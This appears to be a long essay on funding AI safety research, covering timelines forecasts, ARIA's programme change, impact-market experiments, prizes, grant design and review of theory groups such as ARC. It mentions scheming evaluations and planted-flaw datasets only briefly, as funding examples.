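Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the alignment researchers it asked knew of no public test of whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no consensus on what would be good enough. A funder who counts on AI taking over this research is therefore relying on AI companies to judge well when it is ready, possibly while they are racing each other.

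### A British programme that AI progress overtook

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows how fast progress can affect a research plan. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees of safety in places where mistakes are dangerous, such as an electricity network. Some teams would develop tools for describing such systems and proving things about them. ARIA also set aside £18 million for a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning needed to use the tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency funded up to five teams for three and a half months just to write full proposals for this money.

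ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought that many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would soon appear anyway. He also thought the agency would probably have rejected every applicant. He hadn't realised he could cancel so late until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it, and the chief executive agreed.

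ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason for changing the plan. The programme had hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should only operate through a "gatekeeper", a framework for verifying that it is safe. Ammann thought such an agreement had become less likely to come in time, so she put more emphasis on making society resilient.

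ARIA also changed the applications and now starts with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works. He wanted to have an effect sooner because AI was advancing faster, and feedback comes much more quickly in information technology. Teams in the cybersecurity scheme work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system they build. This is similar to the work that impatient donors prefer.

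But the £18 million went to slower work. Ammann calls the theory and tools "long-horizon technical bets" and compares their most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the idea behind many modern databases. She expects the most important uses to come after the programme ends. The work ARIA dropped was too slow to be useful immediately, but ordinary enough that AI companies could do it without ARIA's help. In this case, fast progress made a medium-term engineering project a poor investment but led ARIA to spend more on foundations.

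The decision looks sensible given what ARIA knew. The cancelled competition accounted for about 30% of the programme's budget, and Dalrymple expected to get for free much of what it would have paid for. A funder that had to follow its original scoring rules might have chosen a winner anyway. ARIA's directors had the discretion to stop and used it to respond to new evidence, as a funder should under Manso's model.

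Several teams still spent months preparing for the prize in the original plan before ARIA dropped it, and good applicants may be more reluctant to write a long proposal for the agency next time. Dalrymple was responding to a trend across four or five models, so ARIA could perhaps have acted after the second or third. A rule that it would reconsider the competition after each major release might have saved applicants some work. Relying on discretion worked here partly because one colleague asked an obvious question at the right moment, which ARIA can't count on happening again.

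It is too early to know whether the bet was right. By the end of 2027, outsiders could check whether teams using ordinary commercial models can do what ARIA had intended the £18 million to make possible. If they can't, the agency will have given up an essential part of its plan. Even if they can, people may not use the tools, and Ammann lists how to maintain them after the programme as an open question.

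### How the right share depends on the forecast

Forecasts made in 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than 20 years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that an expert panel's median forecast was 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost.

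These forecasts can change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. By November they had shortened them sharply, after an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such forecasts exaggerate the pace of progress, because the length of the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

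Recent experience gives some reason to distrust the forecasts that predict the slowest AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that experts had mostly underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. However, forecasters who were right about those 18 months could still be wrong about the next 20 years.

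To see how much the choice of forecast matters, suppose a funder divides its money between three-year and ten-year projects that would be equally valuable if they were ready today, and that doubling the money for either kind halves the good done by the next dollar. The best split is then proportional to the share of its value each kind keeps despite the risk of finishing too late. The table counts from late 2026 and treats each forecast as the date by which there is a 50% chance that research will be too late.

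| Even chance of being too late | Three-year project keeps | Ten-year project keeps | Best share for slow projects | Best share if AI cuts ten years to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year (forecast for 2027) | 13% | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
| After 2 years (2028 or 2029) | 35% | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| After 4.3 years (the 15% example) | 61% | 20% | 24% | 42% |
| After 24 years (2050) | 92% | 75% | 45% | 49% |

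If the forecast is 2050, the funder should spend nearly half its money on slow research whether or not AI helps. If it is 2028, the share depends mostly on the handover, which raises it from 8% to 33%.

The top row overstates the case against slow research. AI that outperforms human researchers would also speed up their unfinished work, perhaps far more than twofold. One reply to Nesov argued that systems far more capable than people could still be many years away when such AI arrives, so its arrival need not be the deadline for research. Still, if the forecast for 2027 is right, even three-year projects will mostly finish too late, so the funder should concentrate on work that takes months and on preparing longer agendas for AI to continue.

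A funder who doesn't know which forecast to believe should spend more on slow research than the middle of the table suggests. If each row is equally likely, three-year projects keep 50% of their value on average and ten-year projects keep 24%, so the best share for slow projects is 33%, assuming no help from AI. The share is this high because neither kind of project achieves much if the deadline comes within a year or two, so the slower forecasts have more influence on the split.

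Changing the split with every new forecast would also be wasteful. The forecasters who changed their estimates to 2027 in November had hardly changed them in August, and they may change them back. A funder can increase its spending on quick tests within months, but it may need years to replace a theory group it has closed.

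## Can funders pay for results after the work is done?

Retroactive funders pay for research only once it has proved useful, so they don't have to predict which agendas will succeed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has run his own grant programme, explained the appeal in *Impact Markets*, a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. Everyone can now see that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't, but a funder choosing between them in advance could easily have guessed wrong.

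Waiting could also save money, because the funder pays only for work that succeeded. A funder who makes ten grants to get one success also pays for nine failures and has to investigate ten applicants. But researchers need salaries while they work, so somebody else has to pay them first.

### How an impact market works

In an impact market, investors pay for the work up front. Suppose a researcher needs $100,000 to build a tool that detects deception in AI models. She divides the project's future reward into 100 shares, often called impact certificates, and sells them for $1,000 each. Investors can agree to pay only if all the shares sell, so that no one's money goes into a half-funded project. Two years later, a foundation examines the finished tool and buys the shares for $7,000 each, or $700,000 in total. An investor who bought ten shares for $10,000 receives $70,000. If the tool had been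 useless, the foundation would have bought nothing and the investor would have lost the $10,000.

Investors need large profits on their successes because most projects fail. Suppose each project costs $100,000 and one in ten of the projects the foundation would choose succeeds. The foundation would spend $1 million on grants for each success, so it shouldn't pay more than that for a finished one. An investor who chooses no better also spends $1 million per success and can't make a profit. An investor who succeeds one time in five spends $500,000 per success. If the foundation pays $700,000, this investor makes $200,000 and the foundation saves $300,000. The investor receives seven times what the successful project cost, but the profit is only 40% after covering the four failures.

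The investor must therefore know something the foundation doesn't, or be able to support the project more cheaply. *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, an essay by Impact Markets, a start-up that tried to build such a market, gives an example where no deal is possible. A charity has succeeded ten times out of ten and needs $1 million for an eleventh attempt. A funder who thinks it is 99% likely to succeed would pay only about $10,000 extra to avoid the risk, but an investor who could earn 10% elsewhere would want a $100,000 profit. The market is more useful to an unknown researcher whose work a specialist knows well.

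Time is a bigger problem. Even at the foundation's maximum price of $1 million, the better investor only doubles the $500,000. An investor who wants 10% a year could wait about seven years for that, but one who wants 30% could wait less than three. If the foundation's money grows by 7% a year in the meantime, it can raise its offer, but the investor who wants 30% could still wait only about three and a half years.

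Impact Markets puts the limit on the wait for payment at eight or nine years for an investor who wants a 30% return. That looks too high, because the calculation compares the profit from one success with the cost of one project, while the investor has to fund five projects to get one success. The same essay suggests that most of a scientific paper's value becomes clear after ten years. A foundation that waits that long would have to offer investors more than it would have spent on ordinary grants. If it buys earlier, it has to guess how valuable the work will turn out to be.

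Impact markets can also reward projects that risk serious harm. In one of Alexander's examples, a $1 million project has a 75% chance of doing $5 million of good and a 25% chance of doing $100 million of harm. On average it does about $21 million more harm than good. But nobody can make the investors pay for the harm, so the project looks like an excellent investment, with shares worth $3.75 million on average. This is a serious concern in AI safety because some research could backfire. According to *Impact market*, the organisers of one grant round had avoided AI safety in their earlier markets and planned to screen out projects that risked severe harm.

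A successful market might make good research more expensive too. Alexander mentions a safety researcher whom foundations might value at $10 million a year but who earns an ordinary engineer's salary. If researchers could sell their work for what it was worth, foundations might pay more than ten times as much for the same work. Higher pay could attract more good people, but it would leave less money for everyone else.

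### The mini-grants experiment

In March 2023 Alexander and Manifold Markets, which runs a prediction-market website, tested the idea on small forecasting projects. Manifund, which began as an attempt to create impact markets, handled the trading. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* promised up to $20,000 for successful projects, counting only work done before 1 September. Investors had to have a net worth above $1 million or a high income, because the organisers believed US law allowed only such people to buy the shares. Another donor then offered a further $20,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update*.

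Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Five judges valued each one, and the organisers offered to buy the shares at the median valuation. Only one project would have made its investors a profit at those prices, so the organisers raised their offers for two others they especially liked. They paid about $31,000 in total, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. At least $4,300 of this went to founders who had kept some of their shares, so investors as a group lost about a fifth of their money.

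The most profitable project was a series of workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought the whole project for $300, and the judges valued it at 25 times as much, $7,500. The teacher had expected about ten students and got 60. Although the workshops were over, Alexander still had to predict most of their benefits, because nobody knew yet what the students would do with what they had learned. He made a rough estimate of about $100,000 by assuming that a few of them would become generous donors or have useful careers, then discounted it heavily.

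The judges had even more trouble valuing a project that wasn't finished by the deadline, an attempt to create an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge recommended paying $50,000 because he thought the project had a 5–10% chance of being worth more than $1 million. The other four recommended relatively little, and the median was $1,000. Alexander felt this had failed the founder and the idea of impact markets, which were supposed to free funders from having to guess. He offered the founder and main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and whatever the finished project turned out to be worth, up to $10,000. A researcher with a ten-year agenda would face the same problem, because the work would be unfinished at almost any date a funder chose.

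Some good work attracted no investors. The founder of the Base Rate Times, a website that presents prediction markets as a newspaper, valued it at $20,000, but nobody bought shares. He built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. In an ordinary grant round, he could have asked for what it cost to build.

Alexander gave the experiment 4 out of 10. The market had worked and nobody had cheated, but he and his co-organiser, Austin Chen, disagreed with many of the investors' choices. The largest investment, about $8,000, went to a project that subsidised real-money prediction markets, which the judges hadn't particularly wanted. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Chen gave the round 6 out of 10 and said that a member of the founder's family had provided $7,400 of the $8,000. Without that money, investors would have put in about $26,000 in total.

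One reader in the same discussion argued that early payment dates would bias investors towards fast projects. If only half the projects can show results before the funder buys, investors will choose from that half, even if the others are more valuable. Alexander partly agreed, and said he had chosen a short deadline to learn from the test quickly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how investors would behave if they expected a buyer in ten years.

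### Manifund's change of mind

Manifund tried several variations over the following year. It ran a market for applicants to Alexander's 2024 grant round who hadn't received an ordinary grant, and investors put about $50,000 into 12 of their projects. Five funders, including LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, agreed to consider rewarding successes in 2025. They would value each success as if it were a new application certain to succeed. Manifund explained that investors could only give their winnings to charity, so the profit motive was weaker than in a real market.

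In another programme, for projects that would help Manifold's users, judges offered to buy shares every month instead of once at the end. The offers covered only completed work, but the shares' price also reflected what people expected next, so nobody sold until the final round. The judges grew tired and finished a month late. The best projects had received no money from investors in advance, which suggested that a simple prize would have worked as well. Manifund (2024) concluded that it still hadn't found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

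Two years later, Manifund wrote that its plan to prove the idea through small trials hadn't worked. Few people have the skill and time to assess new projects, and coordinating them costs too much when the sums are small. For example, if the five judges in the first experiment each spent 20 hours and their time was worth $100 an hour, judging alone would have cost $10,000, about a third of what the organisers paid out. In a market 1,000 times as large, the same cost would hardly matter. Manifund still considers impact markets the best method known for coordinating large-scale philanthropy, but others seem less interested. Nobody signed up for a session about them that Chen proposed at a conference in 2026.

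Manifund now suggests that founders who want investors should start ordinary companies or public benefit corporations (companies with a stated social purpose). Small funders could buy real shares early on. Large funders could later pay the company a prize, buy what it makes or invest at a higher price, which would let the first funders sell their shares at a profit. Company law already covers ownership and payment, so this approach wouldn't need new rules.

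This would suit organisations with something to sell. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, raised about $20 million for a public benefit corporation in 2026, by Manifund's estimate. A company that only develops theory would have no customers, and its shares would be worth something only if a foundation eventually chose to pay for the results. Manifund's proposal would simplify the paperwork for such a company but wouldn't make its research easier to value. Much of the existing field also works in nonprofits, which can't sell shares.

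### What was the Timaeus grant worth?

Manifund has tried to show how early donors might have fared in an impact market. Its favourite example is the $143,000 that its regrantors gave to Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution, studies how structure develops inside AI models during training.

Manifund (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient, or $32 million. It divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all sources in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on its whole regranting programme.

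The 20% is a guess. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, so Manifund chose 20% as a conservative figure, but it had no formula for dividing the credit. The calculation also assumes that Timaeus sold the same proportion of its imaginary shares each year. It ignores dilution, which happens when a start-up issues new shares to later investors and earlier investors end up owning a smaller part of it. The table shows the result if Timaeus sold 20% in each of three later rounds, which would leave the first investors with 51% of their original stake.

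| Share of the $160M credited to Timaeus | Value of the $143,000 stake | Value after dilution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9M | $1.0M |
| 20% | $7.6M | $3.9M |
| 50% | $19.1M | $9.8M |

With dilution, Manifund's preferred figure of 20% no longer pays for the whole programme.

Manifund also chose this case because it went well and says it could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. A fair test would apply the same method to every grant Manifund made that year.

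A grant is also a poor substitute for a share price. Investors pay more for shares in a company when they expect it to make larger profits. Coefficient's $160 million is money for Resolution to spend, and the amount shows only how much Coefficient believes in Resolution. If the research fails, the money will have brought no benefit.

Coefficient's belief also wasn't fully independent of Manifund's. In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), Timaeus's founder says that public support from Manifund's regrantors helped the group build credibility and probably played a significant role in attracting later funders. An early grant that persuades other funders to give can appear successful even when the research isn't.

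Richardson, who worked for Manifund, thought that Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway, and that Manifund's money let it start several months sooner. If so, the grant's value lies mostly in those months. He also judged the grant by its original aim, which was to find out whether the new research agenda was worth pursuing. He thought it was, though he admitted that he wasn't well placed to judge the agenda's chances. His assessment is closer to what the donors paid for than the more impressive figure of a 53-fold return.

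### Finding a buyer years in advance

Investors will only pay a theorist's salary for ten years if they trust that somebody will buy the results at the end. The founders of Impact Markets spent about two years trying to set up a system like this. One of them reported in a comment on *Retroactive funding for alignment* that they could no longer find buyers after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind a large charitable fund. Even a foundation that survives may appoint a more cautious director or lose interest in the subject. A foundation that legally set the money aside would be more convincing, but it couldn't then spend that money on something more urgent.

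Having many possible buyers would help, since investors wouldn't depend on one foundation's taste. But most of the money in AI safety comes from a few large donors.

A chain of buyers could also shorten the wait. One funder could buy a promising theory after three years, then sell it to another after ten. If one in five purchases proved worthless, the second funder would have to pay at least 25% more than the first did for the ones that held up, plus something for the delay. This lets the original investors leave early, but it still depends on a final buyer who can tell which theories were useful.

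Sometimes nobody can ever measure the results. A reader of *Invest in ACX Grants projects!* argued that the effects of distributing books would be hard to trace even after 20 years. The reader also doubted that funders would know much more about the value of someone's postgraduate degree after one year than at the start. An organiser replied that they would at least know whether the student had got a place and done well, or whether the books had arrived. That information helps funders avoid fraud and incompetence, but it covers outputs rather than effects, and funders can already get it from a short progress report.

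The founder of Impact Markets also mentioned payments that would depend on humanity surviving the arrival of very capable AI. Survival would be easy to confirm, but funders would end up paying for safety agendas that did nothing as well as for those that prevented a disaster.

Funders can pay retroactively without involving investors. A commenter on Manifund's 2026 post suggested paying generously for large amounts of work people had done before applying, or giving the most successful grantees extra unrestricted money. Either would let a theorist with one good result pay for the next few years of work. The same commenter warned that much of the rewarded work would have happened anyway, and that an uncertain reward gives people little reason to start. Paying for finished work also favours people with savings or a university salary.

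### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

A funder can make its promise more credible by saying exactly what it will pay for. A prize goes to whoever meets a target first or best. In an advance purchase commitment, the funder agrees to buy a certain quantity of a product at a fixed price if somebody develops it. For example, a funder might offer $1 million to the first team that finds a flaw planted in an AI model, or promise to buy 20 licences at $500,000 each for a tool that reliably finds such flaws. Unlike the prize, the purchase commitment encourages a team to turn its discovery into something that 20 organisations can use.

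Neither pays anyone's salary in advance. If 20 equally good teams compete for the $1 million prize, each can expect $50,000 on average, so no team can justify spending much more than that unless it values the work for other reasons. Investors could cover the costs, and they would at least know what the funder wanted. But teams may repeat each other's work, and 19 of them will win nothing.

Describing what the funder will pay for is harder. Alexander considered a fixed schedule of payments, such as $1,000 for each life a project saves, and concluded that it only works when results are easy to recognise. If a schedule paid $500 for each person taught, organisers would teach as many people as possible and teach each of them as little as they could get away with. A funder could instead offer $500,000 for an important insight into alignment that is comparable to some earlier one. Such vague terms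 would leave room for surprising ideas, but investors would have to guess what the judges would consider comparable.

In safety research, a funder can offer to pay for finding a planted flaw, breaching security or proving a stated conjecture. It can't specify the results of Wentworth's agenda this way, because the agenda is partly a search for the right conjectures. If he finds one, a funder could offer a prize for proving it, but he would already have done much of the slow work unpaid.

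## Which funding model suits which kind of safety research?

Every way of paying for research, including prizes, has limits, so a funder has to match the payment method to the work. Two questions from the management scholar William Ouchi make this easier: can anyone measure the results, and does anyone understand how effort produces them?

### Ouchi's four cases

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argues that an organisation can monitor only what people do and the results. He gives examples where it can monitor both, only one, or neither.

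| | People understand how effort produces results | They don't understand it well |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Moon landing: check the work or the results | Fashion shop: check the results |
| Results are hard to measure | Tin-can factory: check the work | Research laboratory: choose people carefully |

In the tin-can factory, a manager who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write down the steps for choosing dresses that will sell, but the owner of a fashion shop can see each buyer's sales and how much the leftover dresses were marked down. Engineers could specify every step of the moon landings, and anyone could tell whether the capsule had returned. Checking either the steps or the result would have worked, but a single failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers watched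 the whole process.

Neither check works in a company's research laboratory. Nobody can write rules that reliably lead to a breakthrough, and people may take 10, 20 or even 50 years to appreciate one fully. Ouchi recommends what he calls clan control. The laboratory hires a few people whose long training has taught them to care about the right things, then reinforces those values through seminars, conferences and journal articles. He accepts that these customs can look useless from outside, but he thinks rewarding people according to unreliable measurements will encourage a narrow range of unhelpful behaviour.

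Clan control is hard to achieve because, Ouchi argues, people can tolerate great uncertainty about someone's performance only if they all want nearly the same thing. A talented mathematician who mainly wants to prove elegant theorems would still fail this test. Clans are also slow to notice mistakes, so they can go badly wrong, and they cope badly with new or very different members.

Ouchi based his framework partly on his work with one company's parts division, and he didn't test it or measure whether laboratories run as clans discover more. Its practical lesson for funders is that choosing people matters most when neither the work nor the results are easy to check.

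### When to answer for outputs and when for outcomes

A funder must also decide how much of the eventual benefit to hold a grantee accountable for. *What Impact?* (Ebrahim and Rangan, 2014) argues that charities often claim credit for changes well beyond their own work, sometimes because funders press them to. It also argues that an organisation can measure outcomes in only two situations, both uncommon.

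One situation is when good evidence links a narrow activity to the outcome. Aravind Eye Hospital in India performed over 340,000 operations in 2012, mostly for cataracts, and its complication rates were less than half those of British hospitals. It can reasonably answer for whether its patients see better, but it doesn't try to measure whether better sight reduces poverty. The other situation is when an organisation controls most of the steps itself. The Harlem Children's Zone runs programmes for children from before birth until college across nearly 100 New York blocks, so it can follow their progress, though the outcomes take a decade or more to appear.

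Other organisations should answer for outputs. In the Tufts Now interview *Making Social Change Efforts More Effective* (2019), Ebrahim gives the example of an ambulance service. It should arrive quickly and give good care on the way to hospital, but it can't control the patient's later treatment or diet. Ebrahim's book *Measuring Social Change* (2019) bases the choice on two factors: how well people understand cause and effect, and how much control the organisation has over the outcome.

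A team that writes capability tests is in the same position as the ambulance service. It can promise an accurate test on time, but not that an AI company will act on the result. A safety team inside an AI company has more control, because the company can study a problem, build a tool and use it on its own models, so its managers can fairly ask whether the models became safer. An independent group of alignment theorists has neither a proven method nor control over any model, and the value of even its outputs is hard to judge. It can still answer for how honestly and carefully it looks for the truth.

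### Matching the money to the work

The table applies these ideas to four kinds of safety research. The grant lengths are estimates, since nobody has compared different lengths in any of the four. They also assume that the funder has already used its AI timelines to decide how much slow work to support.

| Work | Funding | Length | What to report | When to renew | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
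| Capability test or dataset | Milestones or a prize | 6–12 months | The product, its errors and its known gaps | When users need a new version | It meets the specification but measures the wrong thing |
| Shared research software | Core funding | 3 years, with a decision after 2 | Which independent teams use it, and for what | While teams depend on it | People mostly use it for work that doesn't matter |
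| Empirical interpretability | Project grant in stages | 2–3 years, with a review each year | Predictions, comparisons with simpler methods and failures | When the team has a credible next plan | The team keeps improving a bad proxy |
| Alignment theory | Core funding for chosen people | 4 years at first, up to 10 in total | What the group tried, learned and dropped | After an expert review | The group drifts and nobody notices |

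AuditBench, a dataset from Anthropic, is an example of work that a funder could specify in advance. It contains 56 language models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours, so that others can test methods of finding them. A funder who wanted something similar could pay for the design, the first ten models and the finished set. But a target of 56 models could be met with models whose flaws were obvious. For standardised services, Ebrahim advises measuring outputs with quality control. The funder could hold back a quarter of the money until an independent team had confirmed that the set could distinguish good methods from bad ones.

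Economic theory supports short contracts for this kind of work, since Manso found that they suit projects using familiar methods. Short contracts fit less well when nobody agrees on how to measure the problem. Anthropic contrasts deception, which already has public benchmarks, with hard-to-supervise tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge. Designing a good test for such a task is a research project, and funders should fund it the same way as interpretability research.

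Funders can see whether researchers have adopted a shared software tool, though nobody can reliably predict this beforehand. Suppose two engineers who maintain a tool cost $300,000 a year, and the tool saves each of 40 teams 150 hours a year. At $60 an hour, that time is worth $360,000, so the tool is worth maintaining. With fewer than 34 teams it wouldn't be, unless it allowed research that nobody could otherwise do. Project grants are a poor fit for shared software because users need someone to fix faults long after the tool is built.

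How much a tool is used is still only a proxy for its value to research. A tool for training sparse autoencoders could have kept gaining users while researchers were discovering the method's weaknesses. The funder should therefore ask a few users each year what they found with the tool and what they would have done without it. This advice is an inference from Ouchi's scheme, and none of the evidence on grants and incentives comes from research software.

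Interpretability researchers know how to run experiments but not which ones will lead to understanding. Suppose a team receives $900,000 in three yearly stages and predicts that, in at least three out of ten models, its method will find a planted flaw that simple methods miss. If the method finds none of these flaws, the funder should ask for a new plan, and end the grant only if the team can't produce a good one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders among the company's outputs. Funders should also count negative results as outputs, or grantees will have a reason to hide them.

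Manso found that people exploring new approaches need prompt feedback, which supports staged review. ARPA-E has used a version of staged review for energy research, but nobody has tested whether it produces better interpretability research.

The recommendation for theory rests on the HHMI study of biologists. Applying it to alignment theorists is a large extrapolation, because funders have far fewer agreed discoveries to choose them by. A funder should therefore give most new theorists one or two years to explore, and reserve longer support for the few whose reasoning several experts still think is good afterwards.

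### Running a ten-year theory programme

Suppose a funder wants to support four theorists at a total cost of $800,000 a year. It expects the work to take ten years, which would cost $8 million, but doesn't want to promise all of that up front. It guarantees four years and plans an expert review in the third. If the review goes well, the funder extends the grant through year seven and reviews it again in year six.

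If the funder decides at the end of year three to stop, it still funds the group for a fourth year as notice. The group then gets another six months at half its budget to write up its work and help its staff find jobs. The grant then costs $3.4 million in total: $2.4 million for the first three years, $800,000 for the notice year and $200,000 for winding down. The funder should set this money aside on the first day, so that the guarantee holds even if a donor leaves.

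Once a year, the group writes a few pages on what it tried, learned and dropped. It doesn't need to report a success, but it has to explain its choices. If it spent eight months on an idea that failed, the report should explain why the idea seemed promising and how the group found out it was wrong. These reports also give the reviewers a record that nobody has tidied up afterwards.

The review in year three could ask:

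- What does the group know now that nobody knew at the start, and how could an outsider check it?
- Which vague question has become precise enough for somebody else to work on?
- What result would make the group abandon its approach, and how close has it come to one?
- What is the best objection to the agenda, and has the group answered it?
- If the remaining work succeeded, how would it make a real AI system safer?

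The reviewers need time for long discussions, as MIRI warned in 2016. Five reviewers who each spend 40 hours at $150 an hour would cost $30,000, less than 4% of the group's yearly budget. At least one reviewer should favour the approach, one should doubt it, and one should come from outside the field.

A review can still do more harm than good. Suppose a funder could start 100 programmes like this one, of which ten are sound. For simplicity, assume a single review in year three, and that programmes that pass it run for the full ten years.

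| Review in year three | Sound programmes kept | Total cost | Cost per sound programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $800M | $80M |
| Passes 80% of sound programmes and 40% of unsound ones | 8 | $542M | $68M |
| Passes 60% of sound programmes and 50% of unsound ones | 6 | $575M | $96M |

The better review is worthwhile if the funder can spend the savings on equally promising new programmes. The worse one saves nearly as much money but ends so many sound programmes that the funder would do better with no review. A review that keeps 80% of the sound programmes has to reject at least 36% of the unsound ones to be worthwhile.

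Since nobody knows how accurate reviews of alignment theory are, the funder should be cautious about ending a grant because reviewers are unimpressed. It has better grounds to stop if the group can't explain what it has learned, has ignored a serious objection or has reached a result it said would prove it wrong. The funder could also ask the reviewers to predict the group's progress over the next three years, then check those predictions in year six to see how accurate the reviewers were.

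### What reviewers can check before a theory is finished

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows how a theory group can produce results that outsiders can check. ARC wants to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. Ordinary testing often misses rare failures. If a model fails once in ten million uses, a million random tests have only about a 10% chance of catching a failure.

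ARC tries to work out the answer from the model's internal calculations. Its researchers rely on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. As *Low probability estimation* explains it, if people can estimate a quantity by trying random inputs, an algorithm that uses the structure of the calculation should estimate it at least as well.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes one success at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple neural network when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. The usual method, sampling, is to run the network on many inputs and average the results, but halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. ARC's algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how its mean, spread and other statistical properties change from one layer to the next. On average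 over networks with random weights, it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

A reviewer who knows little about alignment can compare the two methods by giving them the same computing time and measuring their errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also launched a public challenge with the platform AIcrowd to improve ARC's estimates for random networks. Part of a slow agenda can therefore use the same kind of funding as a capability test.

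But a trained AI model isn't a random network, and estimating averages is only one part of ARC's plan. The researcher, giving a personal view, is frank about the rest.

| Part of the plan | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights | Better than sampling on simple random networks |
| Finding the structure that training adds to a network | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
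| Dealing with realistic inputs | Definite technical questions that ARC has hardly begun to study |
| Deciding which behaviour to reward | Little recent work |
| Noticing when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons | No precise mathematical conjecture |

Reviewers should spend most of a year-three review of an agenda like this on the rows below the first. The researcher says that good simple examples of the structure problem would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag", so a funder can ask specifically about those examples. Counting only new estimators would encourage ARC to keep extending the part that already works, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

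ARC has also changed direction, as long-running theory programmes often do. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the group's move from eliciting latent knowledge to the matching sampling principle. The visitor had found the older problem philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments. In a yearly report on such a change, a group should explain what it learned from the old problem and whether the new work would help to solve it or has replaced it.

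Some theorists expect to learn quite soon if they are wrong. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Because the agenda now rests on a specific technical bet, the director also sees a significant probability that, if it fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. A funder backing a bet like this should ask the group to write down what failure would look like, then check after a year instead of waiting until year three.

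### The case against long core funding

Critics of long core funding can find support in Ouchi's account of clans. He gives the example of lending societies among Chinese and Japanese Americans, whose members financed businesses that banks would have considered far too risky. They could do this because they knew the borrowers well, but only people born into the community could join. Grantmakers in a small field also know who is careful and who exaggerates, so they can back someone whose work looks strange on paper. But they may also fund their friends and never hear of a better researcher in another country.

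Long grants prolong such mistakes. A group with ten years of money can hire people who share its views and train students to ask the same questions. It can also become so well known that ending its funding looks like an attack on the whole subject. If the funder relies mainly on expert reviews, many of the reviewers may be former colleagues of the people they are assessing.

Long-term funding also gives newcomers fewer chances. A funder that can support ten groups at a time will have an average of one opening a year if it funds each group for ten years. With two-year grants it would have five, though existing groups could compete for those too.

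The most basic objection is that the funder may choose the wrong people. Giving HHMI-style freedom to someone whose ability is uncertain could mean paying for ten years of mediocre work instead of two.

Funders can reduce these risks, but every safeguard has drawbacks. They can bar reviewers who have worked or lived with an applicant. But if only 12 people understand an agenda well and eight of them have ties to the group applying, only four can review it, and some of those may be the group's rivals. A better rule might let the eight with ties answer factual questions but not recommend a decision. Reviewers from outside the field would be more independent, but they need more time and may still miss what matters.

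A funder could also reserve part of its budget for newcomers. If it has $8 million a year and sets aside a fifth, it can support 16 people at a time at $100,000 a year each, with eight new two-year grants starting every year, but it would have to support two fewer groups of theorists. People on these grants would again be under pressure to show results quickly, so the funder should judge them by what they learned rather than how much they published.

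Publishing the reasons for each long grant would make favouritism easier to spot, but grantmakers might then avoid grants that are hard to defend, as Karnofsky feared. They could publish a short explanation and let an independent auditor read the full one. Replacing grant officers every few years would weaken personal loyalties, but it would also remove people once they had learned to understand the work.

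These objections are strong enough that long core funding shouldn't be the normal way to pay for safety research. It makes sense when nobody can judge the work by its early results and several independent experts have good reasons to trust the researchers. If experts can check the results within a year or two, a funder has little reason to risk a long commitment.

### What to tell donors

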